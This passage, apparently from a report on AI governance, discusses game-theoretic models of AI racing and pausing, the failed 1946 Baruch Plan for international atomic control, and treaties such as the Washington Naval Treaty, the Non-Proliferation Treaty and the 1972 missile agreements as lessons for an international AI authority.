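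The risk of disaster per unit of time determines which equilibria exist. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β the smaller rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both firms race than when both pace. If the risk is below this amount, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. If the risk is above that amount, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between the two limits, both equilibria exist. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

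Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when a model is released, after a delay L. A firm can then race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g)L before the other responds, and it keeps that lead if both race from then on. When the risk is between the two limits, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant risk once firms pass safety knowledge, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the delay, and an authority could take on this task.

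An authority might also have to prove that a state has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two equally advanced firms, each of which can stop only once, and permanently. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite level of capability. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind for too long, and both may race until disaster. When each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational, slightly faster news can make things worse, because each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. For two states, this suggests verifying a pause from its first day as well as looking for violations later.

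These are still models of firms, whose profits rise smoothly with capability and which lose only future profits in a disaster. A government might care much more about disaster, which would favour pacing. But it might also see a rival catching up as a military threat, which would make it less willing to wait than a firm with the same lead.

### Why the models disagree about a lead

In the game by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states can sustain a joint pause without inspectors, and a moderate lead can break it by tempting the follower to race. In Gan's game, equality is the hardest case for an agreement, and a lead gives the agreement time to work. One reason for the difference is that states in the first game never respond to each other, so warning time doesn't help them and a lead changes only the odds of winning. When Gan changes only the leader's expected share of control, a stronger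 leader makes the follower harder to restrain, as in the first game.

The two models also differ on the role of fear. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race, so fear alone can keep a state from cheating. Gan assumes that a state would always cheat if it were sure to get away with it, so the agreement depends entirely on inspectors. In Gan's game, more fear can weaken the agreement by making retaliation less believable, while in a game without retaliation it can only help. The disagreement is therefore partly about how governments would judge a small chance of total disaster, which neither model can settle.

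In both Roussel and colleagues' game and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a cautious leader can face a racing follower. In Roussel and colleagues' one-shot game, the follower gambles recklessly for the whole prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower's racing is harmless and can lead to restraint on both sides, because only the most advanced system is dangerous and the game continues after the follower catches up. The assumption that only the most advanced system is dangerous suits a follower copying methods the leader has already made safe. It is much less suitable for a follower that cuts corners, which could cause a disaster with a system weaker than the leader's.

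Gan and the two economists differ most sharply about parity. In the economists' model, joint pacing begins at parity because, when firms can see and answer each other at once, a firm that speeds up gains almost nothing before its rival responds, and a tiny lead brings only a tiny profit. In Gan's baseline, a breakout is hardest to deter at parity because discovery takes months and merely passing the rival is decisive. The models become more similar if the firms hide their progress, or if a state needs a long lead before a breakout is worthwhile.

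Whether information is dangerous or helpful also depends on a model's assumptions about timing. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing a narrow gap can make both states take more risks, but in their model states choose a level of safety once and cannot punish each other afterwards. Stafford and Trager point out that when a race has many rounds, information also lets a state make its cooperation depend on its rival's. An authority that published capability rankings without organising any response could therefore lead states to take more risks. It would need to connect its measurements to an agreed response to support conditional cooperation.

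In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states gain knowledge at random over time, so a follower may catch up later without taking a risk now. This gives a moderately hostile follower a reason to wait that it would not have in a game with only one move. Roussel and colleagues themselves expect that, with more moves, states would pause until further safety gains were worth less than the advantage of acting first. The leader would then need to keep the follower believing that it still had a chance in the race, which is difficult to do while trying to widen the lead.

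Negotiators could influence some of these conditions. They could shorten the response time by agreeing in advance on inspections and penalties, and they could limit the growth of computing power during a pause. They could do much less about how large a secret lead must be to become decisive. An agreement between near-equals that would work if a six-month lead brought a temporary commercial advantage could fail if the same lead brought permanent military superiority.

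## The attempt to share control of atomic weapons, 1945 to 1949

The formal models use assumed payoffs, but after the Second World War two governments faced a similar choice in reality. The United States, the leader, had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union, the follower, was trying to build one. Each proposed a way of controlling the technology through the new United Nations (UN). The American lead in capability could hardly have been larger, since only the United States had the weapon. The lead turned out to last about four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949.

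Nobody in Washington knew in 1946 how long the American lead would last. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how widely estimates varied. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American science policy during the war, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, usually said twenty years, relying partly on a secret programme to buy up the world's uranium that few of his critics knew about. Bush and Conant wanted to share scientific information and set up international inspections. Groves told Congress that the United States needed either an enforceable ban or the best and most numerous weapons. People who expected a short lead were more willing to share control, although some of them may have chosen the forecast that suited their policy.

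### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. The committee gave the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In March they published their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

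The consultants thought inspection alone would not work if states kept their own uranium mines and bomb-grade plants and merely promised not to make weapons. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run every plant that could supply a bomb, and carry out any research on explosives itself. States and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Inspectors would have a simpler job, because a dangerous plant run by anyone but the Authority would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

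The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none had a large advantage if the system broke down. The plants were meant to be available for each major power to seize, unlike Plan A's data centres abroad, which rivals could destroy. However, Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American proposal, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The authority would therefore have given other countries less time to respond but a much clearer warning.

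The plan also depended on separating safe uses of atomic energy from dangerous ones. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding other isotopes, so that it would still produce power but would be very hard to use in a bomb. They admitted that a skilled state might be able to reverse the process. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it never provided the protection the consultants wanted.

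Barnard and colleagues acknowledged in the report that international control would probably end the American monopoly sooner, though they expected it to end anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures of scientific information might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The design of the bomb would be disclosed last. The consultants left the timetable to negotiators because they thought the order of steps might decide whether states accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They also assured American readers that if the arrangement collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position because its plants would still be on its own soil, an assurance that a Soviet reader could see as a reason to refuse.

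President Truman chose Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of June 14, kept the idea of an international authority but added severe and rapid punishment for violations. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, but Baruch insisted that none should be able to veto punishment for atomic offences. He also gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the whole system, including the penalties, was working.

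Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed nearly the opposite order five days later. Under his draft convention, states would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy all existing ones within three months. The National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time, adds that they would pass laws within six months to punish violations. Committees under the Security Council would work out the exchange of information and the means of control, and the veto would remain. In July Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national courts alone. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, another press report, records him as saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

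### Who would have to act first

The table combines Baruch's conditions with the sequence in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which did not set dates, and compares them with Gromyko's proposal.

| Step | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up | If the deal collapses after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plan: negotiation | Some theoretical knowledge | Very little | The Soviet bomb may come up to a year sooner |
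| American plan: authority begins, starting with a uranium survey | Most remaining scientific knowledge | Secrecy about its uranium and perhaps its plants | The United States has its bombs and a better idea of Soviet progress |
| American plan: authority takes over production | Control of its plants, and industrial know-how | An independent bomb programme | The United States has its bombs, and the largest plants are on its soil |
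| American plan: controls fully working | Its bombs and their design | Nothing more | Neither side has bombs, and plants are spread among countries |
| Soviet plan: first three months | All its bombs | The right to build a bomb, on its word | The United States has plants and know-how but no bombs, and the Soviet Union may have continued in secret |
| Soviet plan: later controls | Some secrecy, subject to its veto | Some secrecy, subject to its veto | Each side depends on what inspectors have been able to see |

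Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, criticised the order of steps in the Baruch Plan in a letter to Truman in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process.

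The early steps were also harder for the Soviet Union to reverse. The United States could stop handing over plants if the talks went badly, but the Soviet Union could not take back the locations of its mines and factories once Americans had learned them. Those locations would have helped the United States plan a preventive attack, which some American generals and commentators openly favoured. Foreign inspectors might also have weakened Stalin's control at home.

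The United States took risks too. It could not take back scientific knowledge once shared, and that knowledge could have helped the Soviet Union, which was struggling to build its first experimental reactor. Negotiations could also have exposed the secret uranium purchases and the very small number of American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe report that a military plan of January 1946 assumed the Air Force had 196 bombs, when the whole country had about 7. Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. Inspections would have revealed that the American lead in usable weapons was much smaller than even most American planners believed.

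Gromyko's first step would therefore have destroyed only a handful of bombs. The United States would have kept the factories and experience to make more, so it would probably have stayed years ahead in production. But it would have given up its main counterweight to the Soviet army in exchange for a promise nobody could yet check. OSTI's *International Control*, from the US Department of Energy's official history of the project, gives the rapid demobilisation of American forces as a reason Washington refused to surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

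The dispute over the order of steps was therefore about who would hold the advantage if the agreement failed halfway. The American order let the United States keep its lead until the end, while the Soviet order required it to give up its weapons first. Both orders had a commitment problem, because the United States could not guarantee that it would destroy its bombs after surveying Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union could not guarantee that it would admit inspectors after the bombs were gone. Each side's ability to join safely depended on the timetable, which the consultants had treated as separate from the design of the authority.

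A more flexible order was briefly possible in December 1945, when the State Department drew up a plan that allowed later stages to begin before earlier ones were complete. Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow that month. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. Flexible stages might have let the two sides exchange smaller concessions at the same time, although it is hard to divide an atomic monopoly into small concessions that match the value of, for example, a uranium survey.

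### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

In the autumn of 1946 the Soviet position shifted slightly toward accepting inspection. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned on October 12 that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The historian David Holloway describes these exchanges in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, drawing on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Holloway cautions that their attention to the wording does not mean they considered an agreement possible or desirable.

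On December 30, 1946, the Commission voted on its report, which contained Baruch's proposals. Ten of its twelve members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan next had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so the abstentions were enough to stop it without a veto.

The result also helps explain why the Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto. Apart from the Soviet Union and its ally Poland, all the other members of the Commission sided with the United States. If decisions were made by majority, the Soviet Union could expect to lose most important votes, while the United States could give up its own veto at little risk. Skobel'tsyn had predicted that an international authority would probably be American in practice. Ending the veto for both countries would have made the Soviet Union much more likely to be punished than the United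 States.

Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless for a different reason. If a great power seriously broke the treaty, the other members could go to war whatever the voting rules, and if they were unwilling to fight, a majority vote would not stop the violator. They were probably right about a direct confrontation between the great powers. But the veto still mattered to the Soviet Union, because without it a majority vote could have given UN approval to American sanctions or an attack.

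The talks continued long after they had any real prospect of success. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that the Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission reported again that September, and in its third report, in May 1948, it admitted a stalemate. The General Assembly kept the talks going until November 1949.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, to the surprise of most American intelligence officers and military planners. The end of the American monopoly did not revive the idea of an international authority. Instead, the United States tried to regain its lead with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952. The number of nuclear weapons rose from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

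### Armed forces for the Security Council

Baruch's plan for swift punishment would have needed someone to carry it out. In Article 43 of the UN Charter, members undertook to provide armed forces to the Security Council under special agreements, which they still had to negotiate. First, the Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, had to agree on principles. The United Nations' *Article 43* reproduces the principles in the committee's report of April 30, 1947, which covered matters such as the forces' size and composition and each member's contribution. The five powers agreed on 25 of the report's 41 articles.

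The permanent members disagreed about what a fair contribution was. The Soviet Union wanted each member to contribute forces of equal strength on land, at sea and in the air. The United States, Britain, France and China wanted contributions that were "comparable" overall but could differ in kind, so that one country might send mainly ships and another mainly troops. The United States also proposed a larger total force than the Soviet Union did, with 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft compared with 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft.

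Strict equality would have limited each member's contribution to what the weakest could supply. If China could spare only two warships, for example, five equal contributions would produce a fleet of ten, however many ships the United States had. Comparable contributions would have allowed a much stronger force, but it would have depended on particular members. The Soviet Union had the largest army, while the United States had the largest navy and a strong long-range air force. Soviet troops might have been unable to reach a distant crisis without American ships and planes, so the United States would have had a large say in where the force could go. The Soviet Union feared that the Western powers would use the force for their own purposes.

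For similar reasons, the Western powers and the Soviet Union disagreed about where to station forces. The Western powers wanted them where they might be useful, including at bases abroad. The Soviet Union, which had few distant bases, wanted each country to keep its contingent at home and to withdraw it soon after an operation.

The Security Council could not settle these questions. A 1948 New Zealand parliamentary paper reported that the Council had failed to agree on certain vital issues and that the prospects of agreement soon were not very good. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. When the Council backed the defence of South Korea in 1950, during a Soviet boycott, an American general commanded the forces.

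This failure is in some ways more discouraging than that of the Baruch Plan. Each of the Council's five permanent members could veto any use of the force against itself, yet they still could not agree on a force for use against other states, because each worried about what the others would gain from running it. An AI authority that borrowed inspectors, chips and testing tools from its members could have the same trouble. It might be too weak to examine the best models if members contributed equally, and it might look like an American agency if the United States contributed more.

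### Why the two sides did not agree

In 1946 the United States expected to stay ahead and the Soviet Union expected to catch up, which in bargaining theory is the worst combination for an agreement. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one because they thought the United States would remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and believed he could catch up, or compensate with larger conventional forces. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb."

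The American belief was much less well founded. Groves and others thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium, industry and skilled workers for a quick programme. Yet a rough calculation, which Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman, puts Soviet economic output in 1946 at about 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, so the Soviet Union could afford to compete if it chose to. A more accurate forecast might have made American leaders more interested in a deal, but it would not have changed Stalin's decision.

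The monopoly also gave the United States less bargaining power than many of its officials expected. Secretary of War Henry Stimson at first hoped to trade atomic information for political liberalisation inside the Soviet Union, but had given up the idea by September 1945. Byrnes turned to cooperation that autumn after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. Some people outside government wanted to use the bomb as a more direct threat. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or suffer atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

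The United States probably could not have carried out such a threat effectively in the first years of its monopoly. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later, and its planners did not know where many targets were. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response, and the American public was tired of war. Even a monopoly on atomic weapons was therefore not enough to force the Soviet Union into an international authority.

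Espionage made the bargain harder in two ways. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 sharply reduced American support for sharing control, though historians disagree about how much it affected policy. Espionage also made American disclosures less valuable to the Soviet Union, which had already obtained some of the same knowledge from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A Wilson Center paper describes how Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, drew up requests for technical information and assessed what the spies sent back.

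By then the two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. These disputes had much to do with security and ideology and would have existed without the bomb. They made any concession look riskier, and by mid-1946 Truman had concluded that concessions would not moderate Soviet policy.

Domestic politics made the American offer harder to change. Truman chose Baruch to reassure Congress and soon regretted it. Baruch did not want to be a messenger for Acheson's committee. Once he had told the public that the veto was essential, he had little room to compromise on it. Scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 fighting over a domestic atomic energy law. A more flexible negotiator might have produced a better proposal, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have been enough to secure an agreement, because inspections thorough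 enough to reassure Washington would have seemed an existential threat to Moscow.

Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. Some think Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, expecting the Soviet Union to reject it. Zaidi and Dafoe think most of the evidence suggests that he and his advisers offered as much as they believed the United States could safely give. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants appear to have believed in their plan. By mid-1946, however, the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly to put the blame on Moscow, while Soviet diplomats were seeking propaganda of their own and information about the American programme. The public proposals are therefore weak evidence of what either government would have accepted.

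Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes was enough to prevent agreement. They can imagine success only if history had been very different, for example if the Soviet Union had accepted junior status, or if the two powers had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces and could have found a symmetrical bargain. The first treaties limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces give some support to the idea that equality helps, since they came in 1972, when the two arsenals were roughly comparable. But those treaties created no international authority, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also left the leading powers in control of their own bombs.

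### How far the atomic case applies to AI

The episode shows that a leading country can seriously consider giving up a monopoly. An American government committee recommended international ownership of the most powerful weapon of the time, and a version of the plan became official policy within months. The episode cannot show whether the size of the lead caused the failure, because the monopoly, the rivalry in Europe and Stalin's personal power were all present at once. The Article 43 talks are not an independent test, since they involved the same governments in the same years. Historians also know far more about American decisions than Soviet ones. The case is therefore most useful as evidence of how officials reasoned, especially in their arguments over the order of steps.

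Some differences make an AI authority look easier to establish than an atomic one. The United States and China know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and their economic systems are more compatible. China is also only months behind in models, so an American government has less reason to expect decades of dominance. If Bush and Conant were more willing to share control because they expected the American lead to be short, today's short lead in capability might have a similar effect. But the American lead in computing power is much larger, which gives officials a reason to expect to stay ahead.

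Other differences make international control of AI harder. In 1946 the American government controlled the country's atomic programme and could offer to hand it over. Today private companies own the leading AI models and earn a great deal from them, so Washington would have to restrain its own industry as well as its armed forces. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do, and AI has had no comparable demonstration. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons become less useful once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack. AI has no obvious point at which a larger lead stops mattering.

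AI models are also harder to track than atomic weapons. Inspectors could count bombs and weigh uranium, but a company can copy a model onto a few drives, and nobody could prove that it had deleted every copy. If an AI agreement required existing models to be destroyed first, as Gromyko demanded for atomic weapons, compliance would be almost impossible to verify. The American approach of controlling materials and plants is easier to adapt to AI. Backovsky and Bryson argue in *Going Nuclear?* that computing is a physical process that needs space, energy and equipment, and that American controls on advanced chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment.

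Backovsky and Bryson use this argument to defend the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate founded in 1957, as a model for AI. However, the IAEA is much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946 because it has no enforcement powers of its own, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). Its success is evidence that inspection can work while the leading powers keep their weapons, but it gives little indication of whether those powers would hand over their most dangerous plants.

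An AI agreement that began with a full survey of data centres could revive the dispute over the order of steps. China would have to reveal how many foreign chips it had and where they were, while American companies could still be training stronger models. China might then demand that the United States pause first, as the Soviet Union demanded that the United States disarm first. The two governments could try to start the survey and the pause on the same day, but China could never take back the information it revealed, while the United States could restart its training runs.

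## Treaties and institutions that gave members unequal rank

The Baruch Plan would eventually have put every country under the same rules. Other negotiators have agreed in writing from the start that some members would have more ships, weapons or votes than others. The table compares four such bargains. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned communications satellites, and the 1972 agreements limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

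| | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Intelsat (1964) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | US–Soviet missile agreements (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | Britain had the most ships, but the United States could outbuild everyone | About ten years ahead of western Europe | Five states had tested bombs and the rest had none | Each side was ahead in some weapons |
| Who accepted less | Japan, France and Italy | Every member except the United States | All states without the bomb | The United States in missiles, the Soviet Union in bombers and warheads |
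| What they got | For Japan, limits on American and British bases | Early use of satellites, and a larger share later | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks | A limit on the rival's missiles |
| How members checked | Reports on new ships | Ordinary accounts | International inspectors | Spy satellites |
| What changed | Japan left at the end of 1936 | The American share fell from 1973 | Members made it permanent in 1995, but four nuclear-armed states are outside | Equal limits replaced unequal ones |

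### A ratio for battleships

The Washington treaty limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) reproduces its terms. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which set a 5:5:3 ratio among the three largest navies. With a few exceptions, no member could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

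According to EBSCO, the ratio roughly matched the existing fleets. Japan kept 60 percent as much tonnage as the United States. Britain at first kept 16 percent more tonnage than the United States but gave up its claim to have the strongest navy.

The United States led in its capacity to build warships. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, an essay in The National Interest by the naval historian John H. Maurer, describes how a huge American building programme frightened Britain and Japan during a severe recession. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and took up almost a third of national spending. President Harding said privately that if the others refused his terms, the United States would go ahead with an arms race. His threat was weaker than it looked, because Congress had voted overwhelmingly for a conference and did not want to pay for the ships.

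The hardest argument was over whether Japan would have 60 or 70 percent of the American tonnage. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed. It mattered because, according to 1914-1918-online, the Japanese navy calculated that it needed 70 percent to win a war in the western Pacific, and American planners roughly agreed. Japan therefore wanted at least 70 percent, and the United States wanted to keep it below that.

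Japan gave way because its leaders expected to lose a naval building race. In a reply quoted by Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, senior naval officials in Tokyo told the chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, that they considered 70 percent essential. But they thought a failed conference would bring a building competition that Japan obviously could not win. Katō later told colleagues that a ratio of 10:10:6 was to Japan's advantage because it would keep two much richer countries "tied down".

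In return, Katō asked for limits on bases. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to add fortifications or naval facilities on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, accepted because he believed Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. The leader therefore gave up little, but Japan benefited greatly, since a fleet without nearby bases would have trouble fighting in the western Pacific. Maurer thinks the whole bargain left Japan dominant in that region.

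Hughes also knew more about Japan's position than Japan realised, because American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic cables. Nedved (2023), in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, writes that the cables showed Japan would settle for less than its delegates were demanding. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) is more reserved. Some translations came late and repeated what was already in the newspapers, but the cables did help the Americans hold out for Japan's minimum. Bargaining theory would predict this effect, since a deal was already possible and the cables helped the leader get a better share of it. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had run the codebreaking bureau, revealed the operation in a best-selling book, which is unlikely to have made the ratio more popular in the Japanese navy.

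The treaty had no inspectors, but members had to report the size of each new capital ship and the dates on which they authorised, began and finished it. Reporting was enough because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. Members also promised not to sell or give warships to other navies, and not to build ships over the treaty's limits for foreign customers, which restricted the spread of warships to non-members.

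But members could build any number of smaller warships, up to 10,000 tons and with guns of up to 8 inches. Competition moved to heavy cruisers, in which Japan took the lead. Finke expects a similar loophole in an AI agreement that caps only the computing power used for training, since better data and algorithms would still improve models under the cap.

The bargain depended on Japanese leaders who preferred cheap security to high rank, and those leaders lost power. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, another senior officer, Katō Kanji, wept and swore revenge. By the 1930s officers who shared his view dominated the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and denied any intention of enlarging its navy. In *Press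 Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) expressed regret but recognised that any nation could decline to renew a treaty. Japan then secretly built the largest battleships in the world.

The other members did not use their notice well. The United States had not even built all the ships the treaty allowed, partly because Congress expected further limits to make new ones a waste of money. When American rearmament finally sped up, it shifted power in a way that can lead a declining state to attack. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. Costlow blames the treaty for helping to create this incentive to attack, though it had expired almost five years earlier and Japan's war in China had done much more to set Japan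 and the United States against each other.

### Five states with the bomb and the rest without

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and every other member had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, which tested its first device in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

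The two strongest powers wrote most of the treaty together. They were rivals, but neither wanted West Germany or a dozen other countries to have the bomb, and the treaty did not require either power to cut its own arsenal. It did not have to solve the problem of making the leader and the follower stop at the same time, which had defeated earlier talks.

In return, the other states gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs, which for many was worth more than having the option themselves. The treaty also recognised their right to civilian nuclear energy and promised them help with it. The nuclear states agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but accepted no timetable.

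Countries with large nuclear industries bargained harder over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would expose their commercial secrets while American and British companies kept theirs. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors. These inspections had no military purpose, since the treaty let both countries keep their bombs, but the offer made the commercial burden more equal. Several non-nuclear states also resisted the superpowers' proposal to make the treaty permanent, and won a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it. Even so, West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan until 1976. A third state with advanced industry can evidently delay an agreement for years even if it has no plan to compete with the leader.

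The IAEA, which carries out the inspections, also gives its members unequal rank. Countries with advanced nuclear technology are guaranteed seats on its board, but not a majority. Wasil and colleagues explain that these countries get 13 of the 35 seats, while the general membership elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind.

The inspections have a mixed record. Iran was a member when it began a secret weapons programme, which an exiled opposition group exposed in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned that deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran gradually stopped complying as American sanctions returned. The other parties had no way to make the United States, the strongest party, keep its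 commitments.

Finke thinks governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war would be an unacceptable disaster. That belief was probably necessary, but it does not explain why the inspections applied mainly to states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers feared nuclear war at least as much, but they exempted their own military plants.

Members extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, which shows that an agreement giving members unequal rank can last. However, its disarmament promise has been a lasting source of grievance. The world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing until the mid-1980s, and in 2017 many non-nuclear states, frustrated with the pace of disarmament, negotiated a separate treaty banning the weapons.

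India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty therefore did least to restrain the states that most wanted nuclear weapons. Still, in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today. American security guarantees, the cost of a bomb programme and the treaty itself all helped limit the spread, and historians cannot easily separate their effects.

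### Missile limits at near-parity

In January 1964, when the United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed that both countries stop adding long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union refused because a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent.

Five years later, the United States had become keener on limits as its lead shrank, and the Soviet Union had become willing to accept them. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based long-range missiles in 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding 200 or more a year and had almost caught up. A limit would no longer keep the Soviet Union in second place, and it would now stop a Soviet programme that the United States had no plan to match. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969.

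The agreement of May 1972 set higher limits for the Soviet Union than for the United States on the weapons it covered. It froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. If they retired some older missiles, the Americans could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviets up to 950. But the agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had about three times as many bombers and was also well ahead in warheads per missile. The agreement also left out British and French missiles and American aircraft based in Europe. Each side could therefore tell its own public that it had not accepted a lower rank. A separate treaty set the same limits on missile defences for both countries.

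This trade worked because the two arsenals were unequal in different ways, but many Americans disliked it. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to demand that any future treaty give the United States limits no lower than the Soviet Union's. In 1974 the two governments agreed on a framework of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each. Equal totals were easier to justify at home, though they were not obviously safer.

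The United States later regretted leaving warheads out of the agreement. In 1970 it had begun to deploy missiles that could each hit several targets, and it was about five years ahead in this technology. Neither side proposed a ban that the other could accept, and the American armed forces did not want to give up their advantage. When the Soviet Union mastered the technology, its larger missiles could carry more warheads than the American ones. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations for the White House, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. A leading country is tempted to exempt the technology it is best at, which becomes dangerous if the other side catches up while the agreement is in force.

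The 1972 limits could work without inspectors because spy satellites could count missile silos and submarines. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, let inspectors visit at short notice and stay permanently outside certain factories, according to Wasil and his co-authors. Both governments had to agree on every decision of the joint commission that handled disputes. START's successor, New START, dropped the permanent monitoring. Russia stopped the inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would stay within the limits, but neither could check this as well as before. The treaty expired in February 2026.

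CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* argues that agreements to cap and reduce strategic weapons became relatively easy after the Soviet Union collapsed, because the ideological rivalry had ended. Russia was then much weaker than the United States in everything except nuclear weapons, but its arsenal was still large enough to bargain with. Either near-parity in nuclear weapons or friendlier politics could therefore explain why agreement became easier.

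Maurer applies the same history to China. He doubts that China will negotiate seriously over nuclear weapons before its arsenal equals the American one, and is not sure that China would stop at parity. American governments have repeatedly invited China to nuclear talks without result, much as Johnson's freeze offer failed.

### A shared satellite system

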